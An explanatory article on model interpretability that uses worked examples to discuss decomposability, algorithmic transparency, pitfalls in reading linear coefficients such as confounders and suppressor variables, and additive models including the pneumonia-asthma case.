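# Decomposability and algorithmic transparency: understanding machine-learning systems through their parts and their training

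## What can be inspected in a trained model

Decomposability and algorithmic transparency are two properties that help people understand a machine-learning system. A model is decomposable if a person can understand an explanation of each of its inputs, parameters and calculations. Algorithmic transparency means understanding the procedure that produced the model, for instance whether it always settles on an answer, and on which one. Later surveys take both terms from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), a workshop paper in which Lipton tried to sort out the different things researchers meant when they called a model interpretable. Courts were already using models to predict who would reoffend, and Lipton pointed out that high accuracy gives little assurance that such a model does not discriminate by race. Getting that assurance requires examining the system itself.

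### The pieces of a learned system

People write the rules of an ordinary program directly, but for a learned system they write a procedure that adjusts numbers called parameters until the output fits a set of examples. Any rules the system has are in those parameters. A full inventory therefore consists of the code that runs the model, the learned parameters, the training code, the data, and the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the parameters' starting values and the order of the data.

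Karpathy's *microgpt*, a post of February 2026, presents a single file of 200 lines of Python that both trains a small language model and generates text with it. According to The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), a summary of the post, the program trains 4,192 parameters on 32,000 names to predict the next letter of a name. *The Illustrated MicroGPT*, a walk-through of the code, quotes the line that fixes the random seed at 42. The trained values of the parameters are not in the file. They are computed when the program runs, so someone who had read and understood every line would still not know any of them.

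### A network small enough to check by hand

Karpathy's model is a neural network, as are most current systems. A neuron in such a network multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple curve. *Feedforward Neural Networks*, a chapter of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, describes a network of three neurons. It has three inputs, x, y and z, each either 0 or 1, and its output should equal y when x is 1 and z when x is 0.

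```
h1 = relu(x + y − 1)
h2 = relu(−x + z)
output = sigmoid(10·h1 + 10·h2 − 5)
```

The function relu turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers alone, while sigmoid(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the output can serve as a probability. Counting the unwritten ones and zeros in the formulas, the network has eleven weights and biases. The values of h1 and h2 for a given input are activations. With x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0, for example, h1 is 1, h2 is 0, and the output is sigmoid(5), or 0.993. Every part has a plain meaning: h1 is 1 exactly when x and y are both 1, h2 is 1 exactly when x is 0 and z is 1, and the last line comes close to a logical "or".

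Poole and Mackworth chose those weights themselves. Training has to find weights from examples, and it starts from random ones. A loss function measures how far the outputs lie from the right answers. Gradient descent then works out, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if the weight grew a little, and moves the weight downhill by that slope times a small constant, the learning rate. (Backpropagation, an application of the chain rule of calculus, supplies all the slopes in one backward pass through the network.) The steps are tiny. Where the output is 0.993 and the right answer is 1, a learning rate of 0.01 moves the bias of the output neuron by about 0.00007. One run of 10,000 passes through the eight possible inputs gave Poole and Mackworth this:

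```
h1 = relu(2.47·x + 0.0000236·y − 2.74·z + 2.74)
h2 = relu(3.62·x + 4.01·y + 0.228·z − 3.84)
output = sigmoid(−4.42·h1 + 6.64·h2 + 4.95)
```

The trained network performs its task with a worst-case error of about 1%, but it works differently from the hand-written network. Other training runs can produce quite different weights.

One way to find out what a part contributes is by ablation, which means removing the part, or fixing its value at zero or at its average, and seeing how the output changes. The table gives the outputs calculated from the formulas above, first for the two intact networks and then for the trained one with each hidden neuron (one between input and output) fixed at zero.

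| x, y, z | Right answer | Hand-written | Trained | Trained, h1 = 0 | Trained, h2 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.993 | 0.001 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.001 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.993 | 0.000 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.993 | 0.003 |
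| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.003 |

Without h1, the output is close to 1 for every input. Without h2, the output is wrong only for the two inputs with x = y = 1. This suggests that the bias of 4.95 makes 1 the default, h1 pulls the output down to 0 unless x is 0 and z is 1, and h2 pushes it back up when x and y are both 1. But even in a network of three neurons, what a part appears to do depends on what the investigator replaces it with. Fixing h2 at its average over the eight inputs, 1.048, makes the output wrong for a different pair of inputs. It rises to 0.73 for (1, 0, 1) and falls to almost 0 for (1, 1, 0). The output for (1, 1, 1) is 0.73, which still counts as 1.

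Researchers who alter a network also need to measure how much the change affects its output. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. It is 0 for a model that is certain and correct, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0. The loss of microgpt starts at about 3.3, the same as an even guess among its 27 symbols (ln 27 ≈ 3.30), and training lowers it to about 2.37, equivalent to an even guess among eleven or so. KL divergence compares two sets of probabilities, P and Q, by adding up P·ln(P/Q) over all possible outcomes. It is 0 when the two agree, and because it requires no right answer, it is well suited to comparing a network's outputs before and after an ablation. For the input (1, 1, 1), removing h2 from the trained network produces a KL divergence of about 6.

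### Lipton's levels of transparency

Lipton distinguishes three levels at which a person might understand how a model works: the entire model, its individual components, and the algorithm that trained it.

Simulatability is a property of the entire model. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is so limited that the disagreement can span only a few orders of magnitude. He also notes that a large model may need only a few steps to make a single prediction. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, may have a million end points and still need only twenty questions for any one case. A person can easily follow one prediction through such a tree, even though no one could hold the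 whole tree in mind.

Molnar argues in *Scope of Interpretability*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, that more than a handful of parameters will probably not fit in a person's short-term memory, and that nobody can picture the surface that a linear model with five input variables defines. People who try to understand a model therefore tend to look at its parts. Lipton's definition of decomposability requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. A node in a decision tree might correspond to "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", and a coefficient in a linear model to the strength of an association. The requirement on inputs rules out models whose input variables are anonymous or heavily engineered, however simple the arithmetic. Lipton also advises treating even readable coefficients with some suspicion, since the one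 for flu vaccination can change sign depending on the other input variables chosen.

Algorithmic transparency concerns how a model is trained rather than the finished model. For a linear model, people understand the shape of the error surface (the loss, plotted over all possible values of the parameters) and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on data that nobody has yet seen. This guarantee is useful in a system that retrains itself automatically. Lipton wrote in 2016 that deep learning's training procedures clearly worked, but that nobody understood how or could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations*, had already reported Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's complaint that a simple, guaranteed learning rule existed for every problem that a network can solve without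 hidden neurons, but that no equally powerful rule existed for networks with them. The task with x, y and z above needs hidden neurons.

Lipton cautioned that a model's family does not by itself make it interpretable, although people commonly assume that linear models and decision trees are interpretable and neural networks are not. A linear model with enough input variables, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. For example, the eleven numbers in Poole and Mackworth's hand-written network are easier to take in than a linear model's thousand coefficients.

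Lipton also cautions that human beings have none of these forms of transparency. Nobody can step through the calculations of a colleague's brain or name its parameters. People do give reasons for their decisions, but Lipton classes those as post-hoc explanations, and in the revised version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* he remarks that the processes by which people decide and explain may be distinct. This counters the argument that nothing should make important decisions unless it is transparent at these levels, since society already lets people make them. It is not a reason to forgo transparency in a machine where it is available.

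### Three meanings of "algorithmic transparency"

Molnar uses the term "algorithmic transparency" much as Lipton does. For him it means understanding how an algorithm learns a model from data and what kinds of relationship it can capture. This understanding doesn't require seeing the data or any particular trained model. Least squares, the standard method for fitting linear models, is highly transparent in this sense, and deep learning is less so.

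Other surveys define algorithmic transparency differently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the user's ability to understand how a model gets from its input to any given output. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020) does the same, and illustrates it with the nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new case the class of the most similar stored example. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) credits its scheme to Lipton and to Molnar, but still uses the term in this other sense, describing algorithmic transparency as an open mathematical process from input to output.

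The difference hardly matters for nearest neighbours, because training amounts to storing the examples, but it matters a great deal for a neural network. The formulas above completely describe how a network gets from input to output, and a larger network only has more of them. If knowing that procedure were enough, every neural network would count as algorithmically transparent. Neither Barredo Arrieta and colleagues nor Belle and Papantonis accept this. They argue that the loss of a deep network is hard to survey and that training can only approximate a solution. These are facts about training, yet they define the term by the procedure from input to output. Their argument makes sense only on Lipton's reading, which concerns the training algorithm.

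In law and policy, "algorithmic transparency" can also mean that a company or public body tells outsiders how its system works or hands over its code. Billa and colleagues refer to this kind of duty when they cite the transparency requirements of the European Union's AI Act. Disclosing a training procedure is separate from understanding it, since a firm can publish every detail of a procedure nobody understands or keep a well-understood one secret. From here on, "algorithmic transparency" means understanding the training algorithm, as in Lipton, and "disclosure" refers to the legal sense.

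### Whether one level implies another

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also claim that the levels nest, so that a simulatable model is both decomposable and algorithmically transparent. If this were right, an inspector who found that a model was simulatable would not need to check the other two properties.

Poole and Mackworth's trained network is a counterexample. Anyone can simulate it in a minute or so with a calculator, since inputs of 0 and 1 require only some additions, two multiplications and one sigmoid. But its parts are hard to interpret. The activation of h2 seems meaningful when x and y are both 1, where it is about 4, but nothing in the task explains why it is 0.17 or 0.40 in the two cases where y is 1 and x is 0. Nor does anything explain the weight of 0.228 on z. Poole and Mackworth conclude that even so small a network is difficult to explain. That may be slightly too pessimistic,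 since ablation over all eight inputs did yield a rough account. But the network isn't decomposable by the standard of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, who require that a person understand every part without additional tools. It also fails on algorithmic transparency, since runs on the same data end at different weights. The hand-written network has the same eleven parameters and is just as easy to simulate, yet every part of it is readable, so being small is not enough to make a model decomposable.

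A short linear model can be simulatable and algorithmically transparent without being decomposable. Suppose a model multiplies five anonymous input variables by five coefficients and adds the results. A person can quickly compute its output, and least squares has a single solution for the coefficients as long as no variable is an exact linear combination of the others. But nobody can explain a coefficient without knowing what its variable represents.

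Barredo Arrieta and colleagues could reply that their comparison of model types requires readable variables for simulatability too, so the anonymous model was never simulatable. Simulatability and decomposability are then still nested, but only because the definition of simulatability now includes decomposability. The reply also doesn't solve the trained network's problem with algorithmic transparency. To solve that, they would have to use the input-to-output meaning of the term, which every neural network satisfies. But in their own comparison, multi-layer networks have none of the three levels of transparency, whatever their size.

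Billa and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each of their sixteen methods one main level. They classify decision trees as simulatable, linear models as decomposable, and nearest neighbours as algorithmically transparent. The label for trees depends on a limit the researchers set themselves, of at most six questions per prediction.

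## Reading a linear model coefficient by coefficient

Lipton's description of a coefficient as the strength of an association recurs in later work, such as *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2020). The exact meaning of a coefficient is narrower than this.

### What a coefficient means

A linear model multiplies each input variable by a coefficient and adds the results to a constant, the intercept:

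```
prediction = b0 + b1·x1 + b2·x2 + … + bk·xk
```

If x1 rises by one unit and every other input stays where it was, only one term changes, and the prediction changes by b1. So b1 is the change in the prediction per unit of x1, with the other included variables held fixed. It is the same for every case, whatever the starting values. (Logistic regression passes the sum through a sigmoid to get a probability p, and a coefficient is then the change in the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).)

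Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, give an example with one input variable. The data come from Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20:

```
maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77·(Portuguese grade − 12.55)
```

Two students who are one point apart in Portuguese get predictions 0.77 points apart in maths. The model subtracts the average Portuguese grade, 12.55, from each student's grade, so the intercept is the predicted maths grade for a student who is average in Portuguese. Without that subtraction, the intercept would be 0.80, the prediction for a student with a zero in Portuguese, which is of little interest.

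To read a coefficient this way, a reader has to know what the input measures and in what unit. If the school marked Portuguese out of 100, for example, the same model would have a coefficient of 0.154 instead of 0.77. The reader also has to know which other variables the model includes, because those are held fixed.

### A coefficient that changes sign

Lipton's warning about flu vaccination concerns that last condition. He gave no figures, so the ones here are invented. The example has 1,000 old people, 80% of them vaccinated, and 1,000 young people, 20% of them vaccinated.

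| Group | People | Flu risk | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, vaccinated | 800 | 10% | 80 |
| Old, unvaccinated | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Young, vaccinated | 200 | 1% | 2 |
| Young, unvaccinated | 800 | 2% | 16 |

Vaccination halves the risk in both age groups. But there are 82 cases among the 1,000 vaccinated people (8.2%) and 56 among the 1,000 unvaccinated (5.6%), so a model with vaccination as its only input has a coefficient of plus 2.6 percentage points. Adding an indicator for old age changes the sign:

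```
without age: risk in % = 5.6 + 2.6·vaccinated
with age:    risk in % = 2.9 − 5.5·vaccinated + 13.5·old
```

Vaccination lowers the risk by 10 points for the old and by 1 point for the young. The second model has only one vaccination coefficient for both groups, and least squares sets it to a weighted average of the two differences. Each group's weight is its size times its vaccinated share times its unvaccinated share. This is 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 160 for the old and 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 160 for the young. The weights are equal, so the coefficient is (−10 − 1)/2 = −5.5.

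The average risk is 12% for the old and 1.8% for the young, a gap of 10.2 points. The vaccination rate is 0.6 higher among the old, which lowers their average predicted risk by 0.6 × 5.5 = 3.3 points, so the coefficient for old age is 10.2 + 3.3 = 13.5. The first model has no variable for age, so its vaccination coefficient also reflects the age difference between the vaccinated and the unvaccinated. Old people make up 80% of the vaccinated and 20% of the unvaccinated, a difference of 0.6, so that coefficient is −5.5 + 0.6 × 13.5 = 2.6.

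Including age doesn't make −5.5 the effect of vaccination on anybody. It is too small for the old and too large for the young, and the model even predicts a risk of minus 2.6% for vaccinated young people. A third model could add another input, the product of the two indicators:

```
risk in % = 2 − 1·vaccinated + 18·old − 9·(vaccinated × old)
```

This model reproduces all four risks exactly. Its vaccination coefficient of −1 applies only to the young, because for the old, vaccination also changes the product term. Three models fitted to the same 2,000 people have given vaccination coefficients of 2.6, −5.5 and −1, and each is correct for its own model.

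### Inputs that overlap

It is hard to hold the other variables fixed when two inputs nearly duplicate each other. Suppose x2 = x1 + e, where e is a tiny difference, as with two thermometers in one room. Then b1·x1 + b2·x2 equals (b1 + b2)·x1 + b2·e. The data determine the sum b1 + b2 well, but they determine b2 alone only through e, which may be mostly measurement error. If the sum is 2, the pairs (1, 1), (2, 0) and (7, −5) all give nearly the same predictions, and which pair the fit produces depends on chance variation in the sample. Someone who read the coefficients in the third pair as strengths of association would conclude that the second thermometer's reading is strongly negatively associated with the outcome.

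A coefficient of zero does not show that a variable is unrelated to the outcome. A modeller can drop one of two perfectly correlated variables without losing any accuracy (*Feature Importance*, 2023). Sometimes the fitting method determines which variables are dropped. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares the lasso with the elastic net. The lasso penalises the absolute size of coefficients and tends to pick a few variables from each correlated group. The elastic net also penalises the squares of the coefficients, which spreads the weight across the group. Two analysts with the same data can therefore publish quite different coefficients if they choose different penalties.

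Inputs can also overlap by definition. Virgolin and colleagues asked people questions about mathematical formulas, received 334 responses, and fitted a linear model of how well people understand a formula. The score combines the share of correct answers with the respondents' confidence and is a percentage:

```
score = 79.1 − 0.2·size − 0.5·operations
        − 3.4·non-arithmetic operations
        − 4.5·directly nested non-arithmetic operations
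```

Size counts the variables, constants and operations. Putting a sine around a variable therefore adds one to the size and one to the operations, as well as one to the non-arithmetic operations, so the score falls by 4.1, or by 8.6 if the new sine sits directly inside another non-arithmetic function. The 3.4 alone is the drop from replacing an arithmetic operation with a non-arithmetic one in a formula whose size stays the same.

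### Suppressor variables

So far, the misleading coefficients have belonged to variables with some relation to the outcome. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that a variable with no such relation can get a large coefficient too. In their simplest example, one measuring channel picks up a brain signal s together with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and a second channel picks up only the disturbance:

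```
x1 = s + d
x2 = d
x1 − x2 = s
```

The best linear model has coefficients of 1 and −1, which are equal in size even though the second channel contains none of the signal. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor because the model uses it to remove noise from another input.

Haufe and colleagues also constructed a case in which the uninformative channel gets twice the coefficient of the informative one. The informative channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the right answer, and the uninformative channel alone has 0.04. The best combination, with coefficients in the ratio 1 to 2, reaches 0.92. The factor of two depends partly on the units, because the uninformative channel varies much less than the informative one. If both channels are rescaled to the same spread, the uninformative channel's coefficient is only about 0.43 times the other, which is still far from zero.

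*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the general formula for two inputs of this kind. If the noise in the informative input and the suppressor has standard deviations s1 and s2, respectively, and correlation c, the suppressor's coefficient is −c·s1/s2 times that of the informative input. It is zero only when c is zero. The suppressor's coefficient can be the larger of the two in magnitude, so keeping only the top-ranked variables may not remove it.

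In medicine, a linear model can easily give a nonzero coefficient to a feature that is unrelated to the outcome. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, imagine a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model subtracts an age-dependent baseline, which gives age a coefficient. A doctor who read that coefficient as a strength of association would wrongly think that age matters for the disease.

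It is less clear how often suppressors mislead in practice. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, took recordings from electrodes in one epilepsy patient's brain, added an artificial signal to some of the 38 usable channels, and trained two kinds of linear classifier to detect it. Channels without the signal seldom ranked among the top ten, and the false positives disappeared when the signal was strong. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that people can sometimes trust the coefficients, but say it is hard to know whether a given problem is one of those cases. They also did not vary how the noise correlates across channels, which determines the suppressor's coefficient in the formula above.

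Haufe and colleagues propose replacing each coefficient with the covariance between its input and the model's output. In the heartbeat example, the covariance for the second channel is zero, as it should be. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies this correction to a 400-by-400 table of connections in the brain. The coefficients can stand in for the covariances only when the inputs are uncorrelated, which Haufe and colleagues say is hardly ever true of brain data.

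However, this correction for suppressors brings back the error that including age had removed in the flu example. In a least-squares model, an input's covariance with the model's output equals its covariance with the outcome, so an analyst could calculate it without any model. Vaccinated people had more flu, so the covariance for vaccination is positive even when the model includes age. Age is a confounder, a variable that influences both the outcome and another input, and an analyst has to hold it fixed to see what vaccination does. With a suppressor, holding the other input fixed creates the misleading coefficient. An analyst cannot tell from the coefficients alone whether a variable is a confounder or a suppressor.

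### Inputs without a meaning

"One unit more of x1" also has to mean something. Engineers often transform the original measurements before fitting a model, and some transformations are harmless. If an input is a documented weighted sum of income and debt, a reader can multiply its coefficient by each weight to get coefficients for income and debt. But a model that contains 0.5·age − 0.005·age² has no single coefficient for age, since nobody can change age and hold its square fixed. One more year adds 0.095 to the model's output at age 40 and subtracts 0.105 at age 60. The effect of age is better described by a curve, which is what additive models use in place of coefficients. If an input is anonymous, a reader can't trace it back to the original measurements.

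Lipton thought that a linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs to match the accuracy of a neural network that works on nearly raw data. People then choose between a linear model whose training they understand but whose inputs they can't read, and a network with readable inputs and poorly understood training.

### Whether the coefficient or its reader is at fault

A defender of linear models can reply that each of these coefficients correctly describes its model. The first flu model predicts 2.6 points more risk for vaccinated people, and the model with the heartbeat subtracts the second channel. The mistake was to treat a fact about a model as a fact about influenza or the brain. Chen and colleagues call this the difference between being true to the model and being true to the data, and Freiesleben and colleagues similarly separate auditing a model from learning about the world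 through it.

Chen and colleagues compared two versions of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input variables. The first, which is true to the model, gives each variable in a linear model its coefficient times the difference between the variable's value and its average. The second shares credit among correlated variables, including some the model never uses. Using a logistic regression trained on loan data, they set hypothetical applicants' inputs to the average one at a time, starting with the input ranked most important. Following the first version's ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. In a simulation where drug response depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the second version's ranking found more of the 40.

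So the reply holds for a refused applicant who wants to know what would change the bank's decision. The coefficients show exactly that, as long as the applicant can change one input without changing the others. They don't show what would make the applicant more likely to repay. Lipton notes that people can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits, which doesn't improve their ability to pay.

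The reply also creates a problem for decomposability, because it abandons the usual explanation of a coefficient as the strength of an input's association with the outcome. A suppressor has no such association. Its coefficient can still be explained as the change in the prediction when the suppressor increases by one unit and the other inputs are held fixed, but that explanation applies to every linear model, even one with anonymous inputs. If that were enough, the requirement that each part make intuitive sense would not exclude any linear model.

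Some audits also need data, not just the formula. Suppose a hiring test understates one group's ability by 5 points, and the group is in fact as able as everyone else. A model that adds 5 points for membership of the group then gives equally able people equal predictions. An inspector who saw the coefficient of 5 and had the group variable deleted would bring the bias back. The coefficient is enough to show that two people with the same test score can get different predictions. To find out whether the model exploits group membership or corrects for it, the inspector needs data on how group, score and performance vary together. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues make the same point about protected attributes in hiring, and argue that even a simple model can't be interpreted unambiguously without knowledge of its data. They acknowledge that a model with few nonzero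 coefficients leaves fewer variables to investigate.

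## Additive models and decision trees

A generalized additive model is a linear model with curves in place of coefficients:

```
g(prediction) = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fk(xk)
```

Each curve f takes the value of one input variable and returns the amount that variable adds to the total. The link function g sets the scale of that total. For a quantity such as a price, g usually leaves the prediction unchanged, and for a probability it is the log-odds, as in logistic regression. If every curve is a straight line, the model is linear.

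Statisticians invented additive models in the 1980s. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, promoted them in machine learning because people can read them. They wanted users to be able to understand what each input variable contributes to a prediction, a property that Lipton later matched with decomposability. Their definition allows the curve relating an input to its contribution to have any shape, but it excludes complex interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on the values of others.

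One dataset relates the strength of 1,030 concrete samples to their ingredients and age. Strength rises almost in a straight line with the amount of cement, but its relation to water and age is strongly curved, so a single coefficient for either would misrepresent its effect. The typical error fell from 10.4 with a linear model to 4.9 with the best additive model. A reader can still study the additive model's curve for water alone, because it stays the same whatever the other inputs are.

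Leaving out interactions reduces accuracy, so *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) adds a small number of terms with two inputs each, such as f12(x1, x2). A heat map can display each of these terms.

### Fitting the curves by boosting

Statisticians traditionally fit the curves with splines, which are smooth. Lou and colleagues objected that many real relationships have abrupt steps, since water freezes at a particular temperature and lenders use cut-offs. They built each curve out of very small decision trees instead. A tree with two end points, or leaves, gives one value below a cut-off and another above it, and many such steps add up to a curve. The procedure is a restricted form of gradient boosting:

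1. Set the intercept to the average outcome and every curve to zero.
2. Calculate the residual for each training case, which is the right answer minus the current prediction.
3. Fit a small tree that predicts the residuals from one input variable alone.
4. Multiply the tree's output by a small learning rate and add it to that variable's curve.
5. Go on to the next variable with fresh residuals, and cycle through all the variables many times.

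Here is an invented example with four patients:

| Age | Fever | Days in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | no | 2 |
| 30 | yes | 4 |
| 70 | no | 6 |
| 70 | yes | 8 |

The average stay is 5 days, so the residuals are −3, −1, 1 and 3. A tree on age predicts the average residual of each age group, which is −2 for the younger patients and 2 for the older ones. With a learning rate of 0.1, the age curve becomes −0.2 at 30 and 0.2 at 70. The residuals are now −2.8, −0.8, 0.8 and 2.8. A tree on fever then predicts −1 for patients without a fever and 1 for patients with one, so the fever curve becomes −0.1 and 0.1. After 50 passes, both curves are within 1% of their final values, −2 and 2 for age and −1 and 1 for fever. With these final values, the prediction for a 70-year-old with a fever is 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 days.

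The explainable boosting machine, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released with Microsoft's software library *InterpretML*, works this way. It also searches for useful pairs of inputs and averages over many models, each fitted to a different random resample of the data. For the best results, Nori and colleagues recommend a learning rate of 0.01 and 5,000 passes. The finished curves are lookup tables, so to make a prediction the program looks up one number per term, adds the numbers, and applies the inverse of the link function.

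### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. But another program, which learned readable rules, found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

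Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. If a hospital used a model with this pattern to decide whom to admit, it would send asthmatics home and deprive them of the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew ways to repair that, such as removing asthma from the inputs and retraining, but they rejected the networks because they had no way to find out what else was wrong. If pregnant women also received more aggressive care, for instance, a network might have learned to send them home as well. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single coefficient that anyone could see and change.

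Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on one of the project's datasets. The dataset covers 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died, and describes each by 46 input variables. They used 9,847 patients for training and the other 4,352 for testing. The model has 46 curves and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairwise terms. The table compares models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

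| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so they performed about as well as the additive model. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for a talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, likewise describes the new model as being as accurate as the best of those networks.

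Each term of the model adds to the log-odds of death. The baseline is about −2.11, which corresponds to a death rate of 10.86%. The age curve adds 0.35 for an 86-year-old and −0.27 for a 40-year-old, and a fever above 41.5 °C adds at least 1. If the fever adds exactly 1 and all the other terms are zero, the older patient's log-odds are −2.11 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.76, or a 32% risk of death. The younger patient's are −1.38, or 20%. Without the fever, the risks are 15% and 9%. The fever adds the same amount to both sums, but it raises the older patient's risk by 17 percentage points and the younger patient's by 12. Working out how much a term changes a patient's risk therefore requires the other terms as well.

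The term for asthma was negative, as before. Caruana and colleagues could correct it by deleting it or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. They had centred every term on zero, so deleting one doesn't shift the predictions up or down overall. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the risk, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, early and aggressive care. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 because the data contained no heart rates in that range. Someone had coded them all as zero, meaning normal. By 2023 the InterpretML library had built-in functions for editing fitted models, as *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) demonstrates.

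The right value for the redrawn term has to come from medical knowledge, because the data contain few asthmatics who went without intensive care. The test set can't confirm that the edit is an improvement either, since the asthmatics in it received the same care, and the edited model will probably score slightly worse on it. Making the edit after training matters because, if an analyst instead removed asthma from the inputs and trained again, the term for wheezing, another of the 46 variables, could take over part of the asthma effect. A reader can only correct a pattern that looks wrong. The asthma term stood out because it contradicted what doctors knew, but an equally misleading term that matched their expectations would have stayed in the model.

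### Effects that move between terms

Deleting the asthma term removes the effect of asthma only if that term contains the whole effect. In a model with pairwise terms, part of the effect may be in those terms instead. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that modellers can move effects between the curves and the pairwise terms without changing any prediction.

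Suppose two drugs are harmless when taken separately but add 4 points of risk when taken together. The table shows three ways to write the same model, each in the form intercept + drug A + drug B + pairwise term.

| Drugs taken | Risk | Interaction only | Curves that cancel | Purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 |
| A | 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 + 4 + 0 − 4 | 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 |
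| B | 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 + 4 − 4 | 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 |
| Both | 4 | 0 + 0 + 0 + 4 | 0 + 4 + 4 − 4 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 |

Someone who looked only at the curves would conclude that neither drug matters if they saw the "interaction only" version, and that each drug adds 4 points if they saw the version with cancelling curves.

Lengerich and colleagues remedy this by allowing a pairwise term to contain only what the single-variable curves cannot express. Their algorithm, purification, takes the table of values for the pair, subtracts each row's average from that row, and adds it to the curve for the row's variable. It then does the same with the columns, and repeats both steps until every row and column averages zero. Finally, it moves the average of each curve into the intercept. In the "interaction only" version, the row for patients who take drug A contains 0 and 4. Its average of 2 is added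 to the curve for A, which leaves −2 and 2 in the row. The columns then average −1 and 1, which are added to the curve for B. Moving each curve's average into the intercept gives the purified version in the table.

The averages depend on how common each combination is. If all four are equally common, as the table assumes, the curve for drug A rises by 2 points, from −1 to 1. If only 10% of patients take each drug, independently of the other, the same procedure gives a rise of 0.4. Even a purified curve therefore depends on the population as well as the model. Lengerich and colleagues say that the right population is the true distribution of the data, which analysts seldom know.

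These shifts also occur in real models. Lengerich and colleagues trained models to imitate COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts reoffending. They used XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, and many of the single-variable effects it learned directly had the opposite sign to those in purified models. In a model of Californian house prices, the unpurified term for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Additive models of the kind used for pneumonia are less affected, because their training fits the curves before it looks for pairs. But purification still clearly changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, in one such model of deaths in intensive care.

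Whether two inputs interact depends on the scale on which their effects are added. The product x1·x2 contains an interaction, but its logarithm, log x1 + log x2, does not. In the example above, age and fever likewise interact in the probability but not in the log-odds.

### Many models that fit equally well

When inputs to a linear model are correlated, different sets of coefficients can give nearly the same predictions. Additive models allow more of this ambiguity because they fit curves. Suppose the values of x1 are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and x2 is the square of x1. Their correlation is zero, so a routine check for correlation would find nothing. Yet adding x1² to the curve for x1 and subtracting x2 from the curve for x2 would leave every prediction unchanged. Statisticians call it concurvity when some curve of one input is nearly a sum of curves of the others. *Challenges in interpretability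 of additive models* (2025) cites a study of how concurvity affects models that link deaths to particulate air pollution.

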